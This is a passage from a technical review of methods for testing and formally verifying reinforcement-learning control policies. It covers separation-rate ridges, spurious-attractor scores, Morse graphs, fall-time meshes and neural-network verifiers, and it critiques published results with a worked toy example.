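It also matters that the policy can react during the test. Replaying its recorded actions from a shifted start would give it no chance to correct the error, so the test would measure the sensitivity of a fixed plan. In *Optimal navigation in two-dimensional flows*, Parfenyev (2025) calculated fastest routes through several flows in advance. In the more complex flows, these routes had positive finite-time exponents, and a shift of 0.001 in the starting position, or 0.02 degrees in the initial heading, made the vehicle miss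 its target. Policies trained by reinforcement learning reached the target in the same flows, though in time-varying turbulence they took 35% to 75% longer than the calculated routes.

A ridge may mark strong shear, where neighbouring trajectories slide past each other at different speeds (Hadjighasem, Farazmand and colleagues, 2017, *A Critical Comparison of Lagrangian Methods for Coherent Structure Detection*). Such a ridge may not separate different outcomes, just as two cars driving the same road at different speeds can end up far apart and still both arrive. *Do Finite-Size Lyapunov Exponents Detect Coherent Structures?* (2013) notes that ridges can also miss real barriers, and that further checks can remove false ridges but not recover the missed barriers.

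Even a real boundary between outcomes doesn't show which outcome is bad. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) found that in a type of classifier that works like a dynamical system, the ridges coincided with the boundaries between classes. Such a ridge doesn't show which class is correct. In the two-attractor example, the exponents at s and −s are always equal, so a map of them would look the same if the goal were at −1. The tester still has to run the policy from each side and see where it ends up.

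### Scoring the ridge beside an obstacle

Nasir and Zenati consider ridges near obstacles a good sign. In their view, a policy that has learned to avoid an obstacle drives nearby trajectories away from it, which creates a protective barrier. Their score, mean boundary repulsion, is the average finite-time exponent over all safe grid cells directly beside an unsafe one. A high score is supposed to indicate a wide margin of safety.

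They tracked the score while training policies to reach a goal in three small grid worlds:

| Grid world | Before training | After 1,200 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple wall | 0.0040 | 0.0994 |
| U-shaped trap | 0.0101 | 0.0911 |
| Scattered blocks | 0.0845 | 0.0807 |

The score rose sharply in two of the worlds, but in the world of scattered blocks the untrained policy scored slightly higher than the trained one. An untrained policy has not learned to avoid obstacles, so something other than learned avoidance can produce a high score.

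In the two-attractor example, the score would rank the alternative rule a = 1 − s, which passes from every start, below the policy, which fails a quarter of the time. If all negative states count as unsafe, the boundary is at zero. Just above zero, the policy has an exponent of about 0.22 over ten steps, which would count as strong repulsion. But the exponent is high because a slightly lower start would end at −1, so a small error there is dangerous. The alternative rule multiplies every gap by 0.75, which gives an exponent of −0.288 everywhere.

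The calculation is also least reliable in the cells that the score uses. The published algorithm computes end states only for cells outside the obstacles, then compares each cell with the next one along its row and the next one along its column. For many cells beside an obstacle, one of those neighbours lies inside the obstacle and has no end state, so the exponent depends on whatever value the program fills in.

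A tester who finds a ridge beside an obstacle should run the policy from both sides of the ridge, with small errors added. If all the runs avoid the obstacle, the ridge may well be harmless. For example, it could be the line where the policy switches between passing on the left and passing on the right. If some runs hit the obstacle, the ridge marks the edge of a failure region.

### From exponents to a guarantee

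Nasir and Zenati also use the exponents to limit how far two runs can separate. Take a region with no gaps or dents, so that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside, and let σmax be the largest finite-time exponent anywhere in it. Two starts in the region that are a distance d apart can then be no more than

d × exp(σmax T)

apart after T steps. This follows from the definition, because exp(σT) is the largest factor by which J can stretch a small gap, and the line between the two starts is made up of small gaps.

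They applied this to a SAC policy that balances a pendulum, for starts within 1.60 of the upright position (measured across angle and angular velocity together). The largest exponent they found was 0.7158 over 20 steps. To keep two runs within 0.05 of each other, the starts must be closer than

0.05 × exp(−0.7158 × 20) ≈ 0.00000003

or 3 parts in 100 million. No real sensor is that accurate, so the guarantee would be useless in practice even if it were correct.

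The exponent itself also looks doubtful. It implies that some gaps between trajectories grow by a factor of 1.65 million in 20 steps. Gymnasium's pendulum can't turn faster than 8 radians per second and each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so two runs from inside the region can't end more than about 25 apart. Measuring such growth would therefore require neighbouring grid points about 0.00002 apart, and a grid that fine would have more than ten billion points. The 0.7158 may be a rate per second instead of per step. Twenty steps last one second, so gaps would then roughly double at most, and the permitted difference between starts would be about 0.024, some 800,000 times larger than with a per-step rate.

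A more basic problem is that the formula requires the largest exponent in the region, which may be larger than the largest exponent on a grid. For the two-attractor starts from −0.5 to 0.5, with grid points at ±0.01, ±0.03 and so on and runs of 100 steps, the largest exponent at any grid point is −0.498 when computed with exact slopes. Using that value in the formula would guarantee that all gaps shrink to almost nothing, but runs from −0.01 and 0.01 end 2 apart.

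Comparing neighbours on the grid, as Nasir and Zenati do, includes this pair and gives a growth factor of 100. With that factor, the formula predicts that trajectories starting at −0.000001 and 0.000001 will end no more than 0.0002 apart, but they also end 2 apart. The true maximum growth factor, at zero, is 1.25¹⁰⁰, or about 5 billion. A finer grid would get closer to it, but no finite set of points is enough without a separate limit on how much J can change between them.

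For policies that switch between actions, J may not exist at the switch, where it matters. Suppose the two-attractor policy used a = 1 − s for starts at or above zero and a = −1 − s below. Every step would then multiply a small gap by 0.75, except across the switch. The exponent would be −0.288 wherever it is defined, even right beside zero, so exact derivatives would not reveal the boundary, although a start at −0.001 ends at −1 and one at 0.001 ends at +1. Comparing neighbours on a grid would reveal the jump, but the measured growth factor would increase without limit as the grid became finer, so there would be no maximum to put in the formula. The grid-world policies can't avoid this problem because they choose among a few separate moves, but the pendulum policy may avoid it because it outputs a continuous torque.

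Physical contact causes similar trouble even when the policy is smooth. Kong, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Saltation Matrices*, describe balls that fall onto a slope and slide along it. Differences in the balls' height above the slope disappear, because the balls land at different times and all end up on the surface. The derivative of the impact alone doesn't include this effect, since the impact changes each ball's velocity but not its position. The saltation matrix corrects the derivative by accounting for the difference in timing. *Higher-Order Transverse Discontinuity Mapping in Filippov Systems* (2025) likewise replaces the ordinary Jacobian at each switch before calculating exponents. When several contacts happen at once, as when two feet land together, a single saltation matrix isn't enough, and Kong and colleagues point to a more general derivative that allows for the different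 orders in which the contacts could happen.

In the two-attractor example, the formula can be applied correctly because the steepest slope is known. No slope between −1.5 and 1.5 is larger than 1.25 in size, so no gap can grow by more than a factor of 1.25²⁰, or about 87, in 20 steps. Any two starts less than 0.00057 apart will therefore stay within 0.05 of each other for 20 steps. This guarantee covers every start in the range, including −0.3 and −0.3001, which stay close together all the way to the failing attractor, so a proof that the policy doesn't fail must also limit where the runs go.

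## Finding attractors and the starting states that lead to them

The most direct way to find where runs end up is to start many of them from different states, give each one plenty of time, and record its final state. States where many runs end are probably attractors, and the starting states that led to each one are a sample of its region of attraction.

### Counting where runs end

With 1,000 random starts in the two-attractor example, about 750 runs end at +1 and 250 at −1, so both attractors are easy to find. Attractors reached from only a small region of starting states are harder to find. If 2,995 random runs all end at the goal, we can conclude from the zero-failure formula only that fewer than 1 start in 1,000 leads anywhere else, with 95% confidence.

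Nasir and Zenati turn such counts into a score, the aggregated spurious attractor strength (ASAS). They divide the state space into cells, count the runs that end in each, and then:

1. Find the highest count in any goal cell, h_goal.
2. List the cells outside the goal where the count is a local peak, and keep those with a count of at least α × h_goal. The tester chooses α, which can be anything up to 1.
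3. Add up the counts in the cells they kept and divide by h_goal.

They read a score above 1 as a sign that spurious attractors dominate the goal.

A cell may have a high count only because runs were passing through when time ran out. The temporally aware version of the score (TASAS) corrects for this. It starts new runs from each peak p, measures the fraction E(p) that reach the goal, and gives less weight to peaks that runs can leave:

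TASAS = Σ h(p) (1 − E(p)) / h_goal

In the two-attractor example, both scores are 0.25/0.75, or 0.33, because no run escapes from −1. Like the failure probability, the scores depend on the range of starting states. If the starting states range from −1.5 to 1.5, both scores rise to 1.0 with the policy unchanged. If they range from 0.5 to 1.5, both scores fall to zero.

The scores also depend on α and the cell size, which have nothing to do with failure. With α set to 0.4, the peak at −1 is too small to count, so a policy that fails a quarter of the time scores zero, the best possible score. Cell size affects the score because the formula adds up all the spurious peaks but divides by a single goal cell. If the successful runs were split equally among three neighbouring goal cells, the score would be 1.0 instead of 0.33.

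These are the published scores for finished policies:

| Task | ASAS | TASAS |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with a simple wall | 0.4427 | 0.0544 |
| Maze with scattered blocks | 0.8311 | 0.0550 |
| Maze with a U-shaped trap | 1.2258 | 0.0727 |
| Mountain Car | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 0 | 0 |
| Lunar Lander | 3.9038 | 3.9038 |

The U-shaped maze shows why the persistence weighting is useful. About 94% of the apparent trapping was at places the policy later left. But earlier in training, after 750 episodes, both scores were 1.9835, so no run from the peaks reached the goal in the time allowed.

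The remaining 0.0727 is harder to interpret. If every run had ended either in one goal cell or on a counted peak, 0.0727 would mean that about 3% of runs were permanently stuck. Nasir and Zenati treat the score of 0.0550 for scattered blocks as evidence of a minor but persistent trap, but they describe the policy for the simple wall, which scored 0.0544, as free of persistent traps. The share of runs that never reach the goal would be easier to understand than either score.

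### Why the Lunar Lander score is weak evidence

Nasir and Zenati conclude from the score of 3.9038 that the Lunar Lander policy is "demonstrably unsafe". On the same assumption as before, the score would mean that about 80% of runs got stuck. They report no failure rate or average reward for this policy, so readers have nothing to compare the score with.

The map of end points shows only the craft's position. As in the map of separation rates, every run starts with the other six state variables at zero, but the craft begins to fall in the first step, so they don't all stay there. The runs are still valid because the simulator tracks all eight variables. But mapping only position undermines the claim that peaks on the map are attractors, because two runs can end at the same position with one craft at rest and the other flying past.

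The persistence test has the same problem. A peak on the map gives only a position, so the tester has to fill in the six missing values before starting a new run. Setting them to zero again would test a craft hovering at that position, whatever the craft was doing when it got there in earlier runs.

Some of the peaks may not be failures. According to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* documentation, a craft can land outside the pad, and an episode ends when the craft comes to rest. A craft that lands safely beside the pad will never reach the goal, so it would count as fully trapped. According to the same documentation, episodes start at the top centre with a random push, so most starts on the map never occur in normal use.

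The policy may still be bad, but a hundred ordinary episodes would be better evidence than this score. The zero scores for Mountain Car and the pendulum are better supported because those tasks have only two state variables, and the map shows both. Even for these tasks, a zero score rules out only peaks above the chosen threshold.

### Building a Morse graph

Random starts can miss a small region of attraction. A Morse graph covers a whole region of the state space instead of a sample from it. Vieira, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *Morse Graphs*, applied this method to robot controllers, including policies trained by reinforcement learning. It has four steps:

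1. Divide the state space into cells.
2. Run the policy for a short, fixed time from every corner of each cell, and link the cell to all the cells that its states might reach. To allow for states between the corners, draw a ball around each end point and include every cell that the ball touches. The ball's radius is Ld/2, where d is the cell's diameter and L is the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how many times larger the gap between two states can become in that time.
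3. Find the groups of cells that can all reach one another and collapse each group into a single node. A run might circulate inside such a node forever.
4. Look for nodes with no way out, which contain the attractors. A cell belongs to an attractor's region of attraction if every path from it leads there and none can get caught in another node on the way.

For the two-attractor example, take the interval from −1.5 to 1.5, which the state never leaves, and divide it into 30 cells of width 0.1. Let each link represent ten steps of the policy, and suppose for now that the tester knows exactly which states each cell reaches. The cell from 0.1 to 0.2 reaches states between 0.72 and 0.94. The cells on either side of the goal, from 0.9 to 1.1, link only to themselves and each other, so they form a node with no way out. The result is:

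| Starting cells | Where their paths lead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to −0.1 | The node around −1 | Fails |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | Both nodes | Undecided |
| 0.1 to 1.5 | The node around +1 | Passes |

The cell from 0 to 0.1 reaches states from 0 to 0.72. Any safety margin also links it to the cell just below zero, which has a path to −1. For the original starting states, from −0.5 to 1.5, the graph therefore bounds the failure probability between 20% and 30%. Using cells of width 0.01 narrows this range to between 24.5% and 25.5%.

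A finer grid makes the strip of undecided cells thinner, but no finite grid can remove it. Zero always lies inside a cell or on the edge between two, and the starting states on either side of zero lead to different attractors.

The time each link represents also matters. In one step, states in the cell from 0.1 to 0.2 move to states from 0.125 to 0.248. This range overlaps the cell, so the graph can't be used to rule out a run that stays there forever. The same is true of every cell between 0.1 and 0.9, because the policy never moves a state in that range by more than 0.097 in a step.

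Longer links can make the graph less precise when the tester relies on a Lipschitz constant. Gaps between states in this system can grow by a factor of up to 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3, in ten steps, so the balls have a radius of 0.47. The node around the goal then expands to cover everything from 0.5 to 1.5, though the undecided strip stays the same. With cells of width 0.5, the radius is 2.3, so every cell links to every other and the graph collapses into one node, from which the tester learns nothing.

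### How Morse graphs compare with Lyapunov functions

The established way to estimate a region of attraction is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases along every run towards the goal, as a ball loses height when it rolls into a bowl. If the function decreases at every state where its value is below some level, all of those states lead to the goal. Some methods derive the function from the controller's equations, while others train a neural network to represent it.

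Vieira and colleagues compared these methods on a pendulum, a two-link arm called an Acrobot, and a car that can't reverse. Some of the controllers were hand-designed, including several linear-quadratic regulators (LQR), which act in proportion to the error. Others were policies trained with SAC. This table shows how much of the true region of attraction each method found:

| System and controller | Lyapunov neural network | Better of two equation-based methods | Morse graph |
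|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LQR | 97.5% | 69.9% | 97.5% |
| Pendulum, SAC | 30.2% | not applicable | 98.5% |
| Acrobot, LQR | 89.1% | 26.8% | 96.4% |
| Acrobot, SAC then LQR | 13.8% | not applicable | 98.8% |
| Car, LQR | 7.6% | 21.8% | 0% |
| Car, SAC | 91.5% | not applicable | 100% |

The "true" regions are approximations from dense simulation, but the advantage on trained policies is still large. The equation-based methods need a formula for the controller, so they can't handle those policies.

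On the LQR car, the grid was too coarse. One large node of the graph covered 74% of the state space, and the graph classified no starting states. This failure was at least safe. The Lyapunov methods assumed that the goal was an attractor, which it wasn't for this controller, so they wrongly included in its region of attraction starting states from which the car drove out of the tested area.

A coarse grid can also make a slow recovery look as if it never ends. For the car with the SAC policy, the graph at first showed a ring-shaped attractor, because the car drives in a loop when it reaches the goal facing the wrong way. With smaller cells, the ring shrank to a small attractor around the goal.

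Researchers can use the graph to repair a controller as well as test it. A hand-designed steering rule for the car worked from only part of the state space. Vieira and colleagues used the graph to choose an intermediate target inside that region. They sent the car there first whenever it started outside the region, and the resulting controller worked from every starting state.

For the SAC pendulum, computing the Morse graph took 6.6 million simulation steps, compared with 342 million for the Lyapunov network. But, as with other grid methods, the computation required rises steeply with the number of state variables. The Acrobot has four state variables to the pendulum's two, and analyzing its LQR controller took 1.1 billion steps. Dividing each of Lunar Lander's six continuous variables into 128 intervals would produce 4.4 trillion cells.

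### When the links are wrong

The regions of attraction are reliable only if each cell links to every cell it can reach. Ensuring this requires a true upper bound on L, but testers usually have only an estimate. A policy that switches abruptly between actions may have no such bound, which is also a problem for the guarantee based on finite-time exponents.

When simulation takes a lot of computation, a tester can learn the links between cells from a small set of recorded runs. *Data-Efficient Characterization of the Global Dynamics of Robot Controllers with Confidence Guarantees* (2022) does this for systems with two to four state variables. Like Bayesian safety validation, it uses a Gaussian process, but it uses it to predict where each cell leads. Its confidence guarantee applies to each cell separately, not to the whole map. At 95% confidence, about 800 cells in a grid of 16,384 could have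 wrong links and the guarantee would still hold.

Rivas, Kalies and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Dynamics via Learned Hybrid Systems*, compared ways of building the links on two small systems, neither of which involves a trained policy. One was a model of two genes that suppress each other. It has two attractors, and its behaviour changes abruptly at certain thresholds. The graph built from the true equations had nine nodes. Lipschitz balls also gave nine nodes and the correct regions of attraction, but the attractors were too large, as in the two-attractor example. The Gaussian process gave 19 nodes, and its regions of attraction overlapped the correct ones by only 39% and 55%. Because the Gaussian process assumes smooth behaviour, its uncertainty grew near the thresholds and created attractors that don't exist.

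Rivas and colleagues' other system settles into a repeating cycle around an unstable point. The Lipschitz limit was so loose on this system that the whole graph merged into one node, while the Gaussian process did much better because the system has no sudden jumps. Their own method fits several simple models and learns where to switch between them. It found the right number of nodes on both systems, though it had the advantage of measured rates of change as well as the recorded runs. Trained policies often involve sudden switches, so a tester should probably be wary of the Gaussian process, which is a smooth model.

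### Compressing the state

A humanoid robot has far too many state variables for a grid, so *MORALS* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) compresses the state first. One neural network, the encoder, reduces each state to two numbers, called the latent state. Another learns to predict the next latent state from the current one. MORALS then builds the Morse graph on this two-dimensional space, using only cells near encoded data, and merges the nodes into success, failure and undecided groups.

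They tested it by predicting the outcomes of runs that the networks hadn't seen. Precision is the share of starts labelled as successes that did succeed, and recall is the share of successful starts that were labelled as successes.

| System and controller | Numbers in the state | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LQR | 4 | 94% | 85% |
| Cart-pole, LQR | 5 | 86% | 77% |
| Humanoid standing up, SAC | 67 | 91% | 91% |
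| Three-fingered hand, PPO | 96 | 90% | 97% |

The first two results are impressive because only 15% to 35% of starts succeed in those cases. For the humanoid and the hand, 80% to 90% of starts succeed, so labelling every start a success would do almost as well as the map.

In one of the paper's experiments, MORALS used three latent numbers instead of two and put the humanoid's entire valid space in the success region. Precision was 89% and recall 100%, which implies that 89% of the test starts succeed. The two-number version raised precision by only two percentage points. These figures imply that it labelled about three-quarters of the failing starts as successes. It would give little help to a tester looking for failures, even though it looks accurate in the table.

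Results were mixed for weaker controllers, which succeed from between 50% and 65% of starting states. Precision was 78% for a humanoid with limited speed, which is better than labelling every state a success. For a hand that had to lift a cube, precision was 65% and recall was 100%, which may be no better than that baseline.

Compression can merge states that lead to different outcomes. If an encoder for the two-attractor example kept only the distance from zero, −1 and +1 would become the same point, and no grid could separate them. Training penalises this loss of information, but two numbers can't preserve everything in the original 67. Doubling L to widen the safety margins didn't solve the problem for the humanoid. It raised precision by one point but reduced recall from 91% to 56%.

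MORALS is also a poor way to find out whether a spurious attractor exists. Vieira and colleagues restarted training whenever it found fewer than two attractors. This made sense because they knew their controllers sometimes failed, but a tester who doesn't know that would be assuming that a spurious attractor exists. They also warn that MORALS finds only one attractor if the data include too few starts near the boundary, and that its estimates of the regions of attraction are not conservative. Any guarantee from the graph applies to the learned model, not the robot.

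*V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to camera images. Its encoder takes a short sequence of silhouettes, since a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. The method worked poorly with two latent dimensions, and on cart-pole only 29% of the starts it labelled as successes did succeed. With three dimensions, precision was at least 97% on all five combinations of task and controller, and recall ranged from 47% to 73%.

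On the humanoid, the three-number version of V-MORALS produced a more useful map for safety testing than the three-number version of MORALS. It labelled no failing start as a success, while MORALS labelled all of them as successes. V-MORALS had the lower F-score, which combines precision and recall (0.84 against 0.94), because its recall was 73%, although its precision was 100%.

Some of the method's accuracy may come from ordinary classification, because it was trained to push successful and failing runs apart in the latent space. It is also sensitive to noise. When Aladin and colleagues trained and tested it on noisy images of the humanoid, the F-scores fell to 0.26 with two latent dimensions and 0.30 with three.

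### Predicting how long a robot walks before it falls

A walking robot doesn't settle at a fixed point, and it will probably fall if random pushes continue for long enough, so it is more useful to ask how long it will stay up. Talele and Byl (2019), in *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, answer this by looking at the robot only when its left foot lands, once per gait cycle. They tested policies for a simulated two-legged walker, whose state at that moment consists of 13 numbers.

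They build a "mesh", a list of the states that the robot can reach:

1. Begin with one state for "fallen" and one ordinary walking state.
2. From the next unexamined state in the list, simulate one gait cycle for each possible push, including no push.
3. If the robot falls, link to the fallen state. If it lands within a chosen distance of a state already in the list, link to that one. Otherwise, add the new state.
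4. Continue until every state in the list has been examined.

The tester then assigns a probability to each push, which gives a matrix T of the chances of moving from one state to another. The largest eigenvalue of T is always 1, because a fallen robot stays down. The second largest, λ₂, is the chance of surviving another cycle once the robot has walked long enough for its starting state not to matter. The expected number of cycles before a fall is therefore

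M = 1 / (1 − λ₂)

If λ₂ is 0.99, for example, the robot falls after 100 cycles on average.

Talele and Byl compared two PPO policies, one trained without pushes and one trained with them. In the test, each cycle had a 60% chance of a brief push of 1,000 newtons, forwards or backwards, at one of two moments. On average, the policy trained without pushes lasted 32 cycles, or about 16 seconds, and the policy trained with them lasted 10,467 cycles, or nearly an hour and a half. Talele and Byl tested only one policy of each kind, picked from several for its high reward, so these figures don't measure how much training with pushes helps in general.

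The mesh is most useful for good policies. For the policy trained with pushes, the mesh had only 857 states and, with five possibilities for each, needed 4,285 simulated cycles. Plain simulation would take about a million cycles to observe 100 falls, enough to estimate the average to within about 10%. The weaker policy's mesh had 28,757 states and needed about 144,000 cycles, far more than the 3,200 or so that plain simulation would take to produce 100 falls.

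Once the mesh exists, the tester can change the probabilities without running the simulator again. When Talele and Byl reduced the chance of a push from 60% to 20%, the weaker policy's expected time to a fall rose from 32 cycles to 117. They also built a larger mesh, with 20 kinds of push, for the stronger policy. According to this mesh, the robot would never fall if it received only forward pushes of 600 newtons, or only backward ones, so testing each direction separately would find no falls. With both kinds, it would fall after 32,260 cycles on average, because one push could leave it in a state from which it couldn't survive the other.

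The timing of the pushes mattered as well as their strength. With a 2% chance of a push in each cycle, the policy lasted about 958,000 cycles if no push came in the first tenth of a second. It lasted only about 4,900 cycles when early pushes were also possible.

The method is practical only because these policies keep the robot in a small part of its state space. If the reachable states fill an n-dimensional region, halving the distance threshold multiplies the mesh size by 2ⁿ. Talele and Byl estimated n at 4.23 for the policy trained without pushes and 3.25 for the other, giving factors of about 19 and 10. If the states filled all 12 independent dimensions, the factor would be 4,096.

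A threshold that is too large can give completely wrong results. In the two-attractor example, a run from 0.05 moves to 0.062 in its first step. With a threshold of 0.1, the mesh would merge these two states, link 0.05 to itself and stop, as though the policy stayed there forever. With a threshold of 0.01, it would follow the run almost to the goal. Talele and Byl report the size of the mesh at several thresholds but the expected time to a fall at only one. A tester should recalculate that time with a smaller threshold and trust the result only if it barely changes.

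## Proving that a policy cannot fail within given limits

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no failure occurs within a stated set of conditions. Testing can't provide one, because a range of starting states contains infinitely many points and a tester can run only some of them. If a million random rollouts produce no failure, the failure probability is below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence, but it could still be above zero. A certificate covers every starting state in the range, including any that a search would miss.

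Most certificates need equations for the environment as well as the policy. A simulator that only returns the next state isn't enough, because the proof requires calculating what happens to a whole set of states at once.

### Bounding a single step

To prove that a run of the two-attractor example that starts between 0.5 and 1.5 never leaves that range, a tester only needs to show that one step from any state in the range ends in the range. The same argument then applies to every later step. A set with this property is called an invariant set.

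The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which calculates the range of each term separately. The next state is 1.25s − 0.25s³. For s between 0.5 and 1.5, the first term lies between 0.625 and 1.875, and the second between 0.031 and 0.844. Subtracting the second term's largest value from the first term's smallest gives a lower bound of −0.219, and subtracting the second term's smallest value from the first term's largest gives an upper bound of 1.844. This range is too wide to prove the claim, even though the claim is true. The next state actually lies between 0.594 and 1.076.

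The bounds are loose because the lower one combines the first term at s = 0.5 with the second term at s = 1.5, and no state has both values. This matters less over a narrower range, so the tester can cut the range into pieces and bound each one:

| Current state | Bounds on the next state |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.520 to 0.906 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.688 to 1.145 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 0.762 to 1.313 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 0.719 to 1.387 |

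All four results lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so the proof succeeds. Two or three equal pieces would not have been enough. The bounds cover every state in each piece, unlike the earlier pendulum guarantee, which relied on growth rates measured at separate grid points.

As with other grid methods, the amount of computation rises steeply with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable's range into four gives 4,096 pieces for six variables and about 16.8 million for twelve.

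Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. Between 0.5 and 1.5, the curve s³ lies below the line 3.25s − 1.5 and above the line 3s − 2. Substituting these lines into the equation shows that the next state is at least 0.4375s + 0.375 and at most 0.5s + 0.5. Over the whole range, this gives bounds of 0.594 and 1.25, which prove the claim without splitting. The bounds are tighter because the lines keep s in the formula, so both terms must use the same value of s.

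### Bounding a neural network

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a widely used verifier applies linear bounds to neural networks. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's input z is always positive or always negative over the set of states, the unit is exactly linear there. Otherwise, the verifier bounds the unit's output between two lines. For example, if z is between −1 and 3, the output is at least 0 and at most 0.75(z + 1).

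The verifier substitutes these lines backwards from the network's output, layer by layer, until it has a bound in terms of the original state. This takes about as long as calculating a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. If the bound on a piece is too loose, the verifier cuts the piece in two and bounds each part separately. The lines also have fewer bends to enclose on smaller pieces.

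The program usually searches for a counterexample before calculating any bounds, because a single counterexample proves that the policy can fail within the given limits. It returns "verified", "falsified", or, if it runs out of time, "unknown".

Bounds on the policy's output prove little by themselves. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out that correctness depends on the closed loop, so the calculation has to include the environment's equations.

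### Following a set of states step by step

Reachability analysis calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach after one step, then repeats the calculation from that set for the next step. If none of these sets overlaps the failure states, the policy is safe for the number of steps calculated. This method doesn't require the tester to find an invariant set.

The bounds get looser with each step. From starts between 0.9 and 1.1 in the two-attractor example, the true range shrinks to between 0.943 and 1.042 after one step and keeps shrinking. Interval arithmetic without splitting gives 0.79 to 1.19 after one step, 0.57 to 1.37 after two and 0.07 to 1.66 after three. After four, it gives −1.06 to 2.08, so the analysis can no longer rule out failure, even though the policy started close to its goal.

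*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes how early tools passed bounds on the network's output to separate programs that analysed the physical system. Some newer tools combine the network and the physical system in one formula that records how each later state depends on the starting state, which prevents much of this growth.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare such tools on 12 tasks using the same hardware. The table gives the time that three of the tools took to complete a proof on six task versions:

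| Task | State variables | Policy's hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 units | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 of 64 | 5 s | 3 s | 7 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, training on sets | 4 | 2 of 64 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
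| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | not proved | no result | not proved |

The navigation and docking policies came from reinforcement learning. One navigation policy was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, which made it much easier to verify. CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces for it, compared with 640 for the ordinary policy.

These proofs cover short periods and fairly small sets of starting states. The navigation robot starts at rest in a square 0.2 wide and drives for six seconds. The quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, starts level, with each position and velocity value within 0.4 of zero, and flies for five seconds. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only for starting values within 0.004 of zero. That range is a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions, so the set of starting states has a trillionth of the volume.

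### Verifying a Lyapunov function

A Lyapunov function decreases at every step towards the goal, so a tester can use one to prove, without tracing individual runs, that they reach the goal.

For the two-attractor example, let V(s) = (s − 1)², the squared distance from the goal. Each step multiplies the distance by |1 − 0.25s(s + 1)|. For s between 0.5 and 1.5, this factor is at most 0.8125, so the distance shrinks by at least 18.75% a step. Every run that starts in this range therefore converges to +1, whereas the interval proof showed only that it stays in the range.

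To prove that runs reach the goal, V has to decrease at every state where it is below some level ρ, so that no run can leave that region. In this example ρ = 1 works, which proves that every start between 0 and 2 leads to the goal. A decrease at the starting state alone does not prove that a run reaches the goal. From s = 2.3, V falls from 1.69 to 1.36, but the state jumps to −0.167 and the run ends at −1.

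Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, turned this into a condition that a verifier can check over a box B. With s' as the next state, every s in B must satisfy one of these:

- V(s') ≤ (1 − κ)V(s), and s' is in B
- V(s) ≥ ρ

κ is a small fraction by which V must fall at each step. If the condition holds, and V is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, then every start in the box with V below ρ leads to the goal. The choice of κ affects how much the tester can prove. In the two-attractor example, V falls slowly near zero, so with κ = 0.1 the proved region shrinks to between about 0.175 and 1.825.

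Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, including at states from which the policy might not reach the goal. For a quadrotor restricted to a vertical plane, Yang and colleagues could always find states that violated this requirement, so no proof was possible. Their method requires V to fall only within the region it certifies.

They trained the policy and V together, repeatedly searching for states that violated the condition and training on them. A policy can pass every such search and still be slow to verify, because the search tests single states while the verifier needs tight bounds over whole pieces. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, therefore included the verifier's bounds in training. Training also split the box into pieces, which they gave to the verifier as a starting point:

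| System | State variables | Share of the box proved | Time for the proof | Pieces the verifier visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 88% | 1.8 s | 12 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 8% | 2.7 s | 17,940 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1% | 49 s | 154 million |
| Planar quadrotor, estimated state | 8 | 0.1% | 48 min | 2.7 billion |

The pendulum proof needed only 12 pieces because training had already produced 68,686, and the verifier could prove nearly all of them without further splitting. Without the pieces from training, the proof for the eight-variable system didn't finish in 12 hours. Yang and colleagues' policy for that system took 8.9 hours to verify over a region 164 times smaller.

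The small shares for the larger systems are less bad than they look, because in six dimensions a box with sides 46% as long as the original's has only 1% of its volume. The small size of the policies is a more serious limitation. The quadrotor policies have just two layers of eight units and were trained to suit the proof. A tester with a finished policy can keep it fixed and train only V, but the policy may not have been trained to be easy to verify.

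Proofs take longer when the model describes continuous motion instead of separate steps. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) needed 21 hours to verify a cart-pole policy, though over a much larger region than earlier methods had proved. For a six-variable quadrotor, they proved in 58 hours only that runs never leave a certain region. The verifier checked that V decreases in a thin band around the region's edge, so no run can leave, but this doesn't show that the run reaches the goal.

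### Why "not proved" does not mean "unsafe"

In the same study, the researchers couldn't verify a policy for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. More than a million sampled runs all reached the goal, but a search found states where V didn't decrease. This V therefore isn't a valid certificate, although runs from those states could still succeed, and a different V might prove that they do.

A proof can also fail because of the way the equation is written. In the two-attractor example, a state that starts between 0 and 1.5 never becomes negative. Plain interval arithmetic can't prove this from the expanded form, 1.25s − 0.25s³, however finely the tester splits the range, because the lower bound it computes for the piece from 0 to w is always −0.25w³. With the factored form used earlier, s(1.25 − 0.25s²), it can prove this without splitting the range.

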